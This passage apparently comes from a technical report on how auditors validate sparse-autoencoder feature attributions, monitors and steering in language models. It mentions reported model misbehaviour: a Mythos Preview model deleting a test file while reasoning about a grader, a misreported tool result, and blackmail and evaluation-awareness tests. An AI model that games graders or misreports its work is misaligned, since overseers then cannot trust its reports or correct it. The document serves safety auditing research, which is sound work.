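| Helping to deceive a user, and sycophancy | Scores stayed near zero |
| Biology questions | No significant change |

Suppression reduced unspoken awareness of being tested in the blackmail test but left it fairly common, as measured by a second model trained to describe Claude's activations. The null results therefore don't show how Claude would behave if it didn't suspect a test. A clear internal signal also doesn't guarantee a large effect on behaviour. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness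 has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* that no single feature acts as a switch for refusal, and that the apparent advantage of sparse features over ordinary steering depends heavily on the comparison. Features selected for predicting a model's mistakes also gave only weak control over the model. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered such features by one, two and four standard deviations on multiple-choice questions. The effect grew at each step in 51.8% of 8,256 cases, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features.

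### Three claims an audit may make

An auditor needs different evidence to claim that a high-scoring feature explains an output, that changing the feature will control the behaviour, and, after checking the whole ranked list, that no dangerous feature is involved.

*Explanation* is a claim about what happened in the unmodified model on one prompt. It fails if the score describes a probe instead of the model, or if the graph leaves out a path through attention. A null ablation does not refute it, because self-repair can hide a real contribution. Nor does a successful intervention prove it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example in which a patch changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. In a simplified version, the activations have two coordinates:

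- The first is 2 on one prompt and 0 on the other, but later layers ignore it.
- The second determines the output, but is 0 on both prompts.

Patching along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes moves the activations from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and changes the output. The patch uses the signal in a coordinate that has no effect on the output to change a coordinate that carries no signal.

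*Control* is a claim about what a particular change will do on future prompts. An auditor can make this claim without understanding the original computation, but needs to have tested the change. A true explanation of the computation is not enough, because redundancy and self-repair can make the effect too small, a wrong or lost sign can reverse it, and an effect at one dose may not hold at another.

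*Absence* is the claim that no dangerous feature matters here. One counterexample refutes it, so everything that can make a score too low counts against it:

- Saturation, cancelling paths and redundancy can all bring the score of an important feature close to zero.
- An attribution graph leaves out inactive features and whatever its error nodes stand for.
- An intervention can change which features the SAE selects as active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) predicts these changes from how close each feature is to the cutoff, while ordinary graphs keep the original selection.
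- The SAE may not contain the feature at all.

The last possibility may have occurred in Mythos Preview. In one training episode the model deleted a test file, and a tool that describes activations in words found signs of reasoning about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens. Anthropic found no corresponding SAE feature and suspects that its SAEs were too small to have learned one. An audit that relied on the SAE alone would have missed it. (Anthropic didn't test whether the reasoning affected what the model did.)

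An audit's weakest claim is that a model has no harmful features, because it needs evidence about features the auditor never examined, including some the tools can't represent. Testing only the top-ranked features can't show that the rest are harmless, however many tests the auditor runs, though a single confirmed effect can support a narrow claim of control.

### What an auditor may conclude from a test

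| Score and measured effect | What the auditor may conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High score, matching effect | Changing the feature affects this output in the predicted direction on these prompts | Other doses, new prompts, and whether the feature's label is right |
| High score, no effect | This intervention on this feature alone doesn't control the output | Substitutes, self-repair, and whether the score used the same output and replacement value |
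| High score, reversed effect | Suppressing the feature to reduce the behaviour would be a mistake | Whether a ranking hid a negative sign or the signed score was wrong |
| Low score, large effect | The ranking misses important features and can't support a claim of absence | How many other features it misses, and why |

A high attribution score with no intervention effect is the easiest result to misread. In the capped example min(1, a + b), ablating either feature alone has no effect, so an auditor who tested them separately could clear both, even though they are the only two causes of the output.

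### Clamping the wrong feature

An attribution ranking could lead auditors to a harmful fix. Suppose a model sometimes complies with dangerous requests, and let y be the logit for complying minus the logit for refusing. On one dangerous request, three features contribute additively to y.

| Feature | Contribution to y | Share of total influence | y if set to zero | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
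| Dangerous request | −4 | 53% | 3.5 | 97% |
| Follow the instruction | +3 | 40% | −3.5 | 3% |
| Technical topic | +0.5 | 7% | −1 | 27% |

With all three features active, y is −0.5. If we treat the two answers as the only options, the model complies 38% of the time. The "dangerous request" feature ranks first by absolute influence, and it is the main reason the model ever refuses. Clamping it to zero raises compliance from 38% to 97%. An auditor could mistake this feature for the cause of compliance because of its label and because it is most active on the prompts the auditor is worried about.

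The auditor could easily miss the damage because the feature is inactive on harmless prompts. Clamping it there changes nothing, so the model would do as well as before on ordinary benchmarks. Only tests on dangerous requests would expose the problem. The auditor could have avoided the mistake by checking the sign of the contribution before clamping the feature.

### Monitoring and steering need different features

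A feature that is useless for steering may still be useful for monitoring. Monitoring requires a feature that is active when a concept is present and mostly inactive otherwise, while steering requires a direction that changes the output when added. Bal shows that the reverse can also happen, with a single SAE feature failing as a monitor but still working for steering.

Bal trained a small artificial model to represent 32 known concepts in eight dimensions, of which it represented 22 well. Some pairs of concepts shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for such a pair, and because its encoder let only positive values through, the feature was active for only one of the two concepts. Ignoring sign, the feature's direction still matched the second concept almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.9997 in one case. In all five mismatches of this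 kind, ablating the feature when only the second concept was present had no effect, because the feature was already inactive, but steering along the negative of its direction raised that concept's output by 143 to 310 times the average change in the others.

Bal calls a match causally inert if the SAE feature is never active when the concept is present.

| SAE | Matches counted | Inert |
|---|---|---|
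| Poor SAE, first run | 22 | 17 (77%) |
| Poor SAE, repeat run | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| Good SAE | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Published SAE for GPT-2 Small | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Bal's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, but only about a tenth of concepts had a match that good in the poor SAE's first run. The figure must therefore be a share of all best matches, including those below the threshold. The repeat run counts only matches above the threshold, so its 17% is a better guide. The GPT-2 figure comes from one inert match out of seven, at a lower threshold of 0.5. These rates shouldn't be applied to other models, but auditors can check for the underlying problem by running the SAE on examples of the concept to see whether the feature ever becomes active, which takes almost no compute.

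Bal recommends ablation to validate a monitor. In the artificial model this makes sense, because the output is a reconstruction of the concepts. In a language model, a feature can detect a concept reliably without affecting the output under study. The deception features that became active after Claude had reported 491 could not have caused that report, but they might help a monitor find similar cases. Anthropic similarly uses interpretability in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) as evidence that the model is aware of breaking rules while it does so. This evidence doesn't show that suppressing the awareness would make the behaviour less common.

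A combined score can hide the difference between how well a feature responds to a concept and how well it steers the model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do interpretability research, measures how strongly a feature responds to a concept, how selectively it responds, and how well steering with it works. It reports all three scores but ranks agents by the average of the three. A feature that scored 100 on both response measures and 0 on steering would average 67.

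Even a good monitor raises many false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is dangerous, and a feature is active on 95% of dangerous responses and 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 responses, a monitor using this feature would flag 95 dangerous responses and 999 safe ones, so about 9% of its alarms would be correct. This supports Bal's advice to use feature activity to choose cases for closer review, and never to let it trigger automatic action by itself. Bal also recommends repeating the validation whenever someone retrains the SAE.

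### A validation procedure

The following procedure addresses the main causes of disagreement. Few published audits include all of it.

1. **Record signed predictions.** Before intervening, choose the output, the replacement value and the token positions, and write down each feature's signed score for that exact change.
2. **Test the top features exactly.** Ablate each one and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed compare each intervention with a run in which the SAE rewrites the activations but nobody edits a feature. Otherwise the SAE's reconstruction error could look like an effect of the ablation.
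3. **Test a random sample of the rest.** This is the only step that estimates how many important features the ranking missed. Inactive features need steering instead of ablation.
4. **Ablate groups.** Group the features that might replace each other. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, so they are natural candidates for a group.
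5. **Use several doses in both directions.** Include small changes, which test the gradient, and the dose that a developer would actually use.
6. **Compare with matched controls.** Choose other features with similar activity, change them by the same amount, and check that the model still writes coherent text.
7. **Repeat on held-out prompts.** These should include prompts that ought to trigger the behaviour, prompts that ought not to, and different wordings of both.

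The results should include more than one measure of agreement. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims, with five dimensions and an integrated protocol. Its effect-size error and rank correlation apply directly to attribution, and an auditor should add sign agreement. When an auditor claims that something is absent, the most useful number is the count of large effects among the randomly chosen features, because if the auditor otherwise tests only the top-ranked features, the other measures can't detect what the ranking missed.

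A simple calculation shows how little a clean sample proves. If n randomly chosen features have no large effects, then with 95% confidence the share of features that do is below about

3 / n

If tests of 300 features find no large effect, up to 1% of the remaining features could still have one. That could be 50 features if 5,000 are active on the prompt, or 20,000 in an SAE with two million features. Lowering the second limit to ten features would take more than half a million tests, and the result would still apply only to features tested one at a time, with one intervention, on the sampled prompts.

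Kramár and colleagues' method of patching random subsets can cover more components per run, but it assumes that effects roughly add up, which is false for redundant features.

### What the procedure costs

The table gives the cost of a modest audit with 20 top features, 300 randomly chosen ones and ten groups.

| Test | Interventions | Prompts | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the top features | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
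| Ablate the random sample | 300 | 50 | 15,000 |
| Ablate ten groups and five controls for each | 60 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Steer the top features at four doses | 80 | 50 | 4,000 |
| Steer five controls per feature at each dose | 400 | 50 | 20,000 |
| Repeat the feature and group ablations on new prompts | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Total | | | 44,500 |

Attribution patching on the same 50 prompts would take about 150 passes through the model, while the full procedure needs roughly 300 times as many, or about 45,000. That is still manageable if each pass only measures a few logits. At ten passes per second, the full procedure would take about 75 minutes.

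The audit takes much more work if the behaviour appears only in longer text. With five completions of 500 tokens per run, it would generate about 111 million tokens, and a grader would have to read them all. Auditors can avoid most of this work by using logits to narrow the list and generating text only for the remaining features. They could also use Zhang and Wang's Screen–Flag–Fix to direct exact tests towards the least reliable scores. Neither shortcut should replace the random sample, since both can miss a feature for the same reason as the original ranking.

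An auditor may not need every step. An auditor who claims only that suppressing one feature reduces sycophancy can skip the random sample and use the runs for doses, controls and new prompts. If the claim is that a graph explains a single output, testing the graph's intermediate steps matters more than testing new prompts.

Access may be a greater obstacle than computation. All of these tests require the model's activations, which outside auditors often can't see or change. If they have to rely on the developer's experiments, they should at least ask for the signed predictions and the results for controls and failed features.

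### The value of cheap screening

Most of these criticisms apply to audits that stop at the ranking. Attribution graphs were introduced as a source of hypotheses, which were then tested with interventions. Used this way, a ranking can be wrong about most of the features it places highest and still save a lot of work. Suppose that 200 of an SAE's two million features affect a behaviour. Testing features at random would find one in every 10,000 tests on average. If 20 of the top 100 features by attribution affect the behaviour, 80% of that list is wrong, but testing it would still find one in every five tests.

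Errors in an attribution ranking matter less when an auditor uses it only to choose which features to test by intervention. If a highly ranked feature lacks the predicted effect, the intervention will reveal this, and the auditor will have wasted one test. Missing a feature does no harm if the auditor only needs some way to influence the behaviour and finds other features that work. It becomes a serious error only when the auditor treats the ranking as a complete list of the features that matter.

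Screening can also correct a mistaken interpretation. For the misreported tool result, the graph gave the researchers a specific alternative interpretation to check, which a list of alarming labels would not have done.

When the internal evidence remains unclear, auditors may get a more direct answer from other methods. Anthropic had trouble tracing the changes in Mythos Preview's misbehaviour to particular features, but in some cases found a likely source by searching the training data for key phrases and commands.
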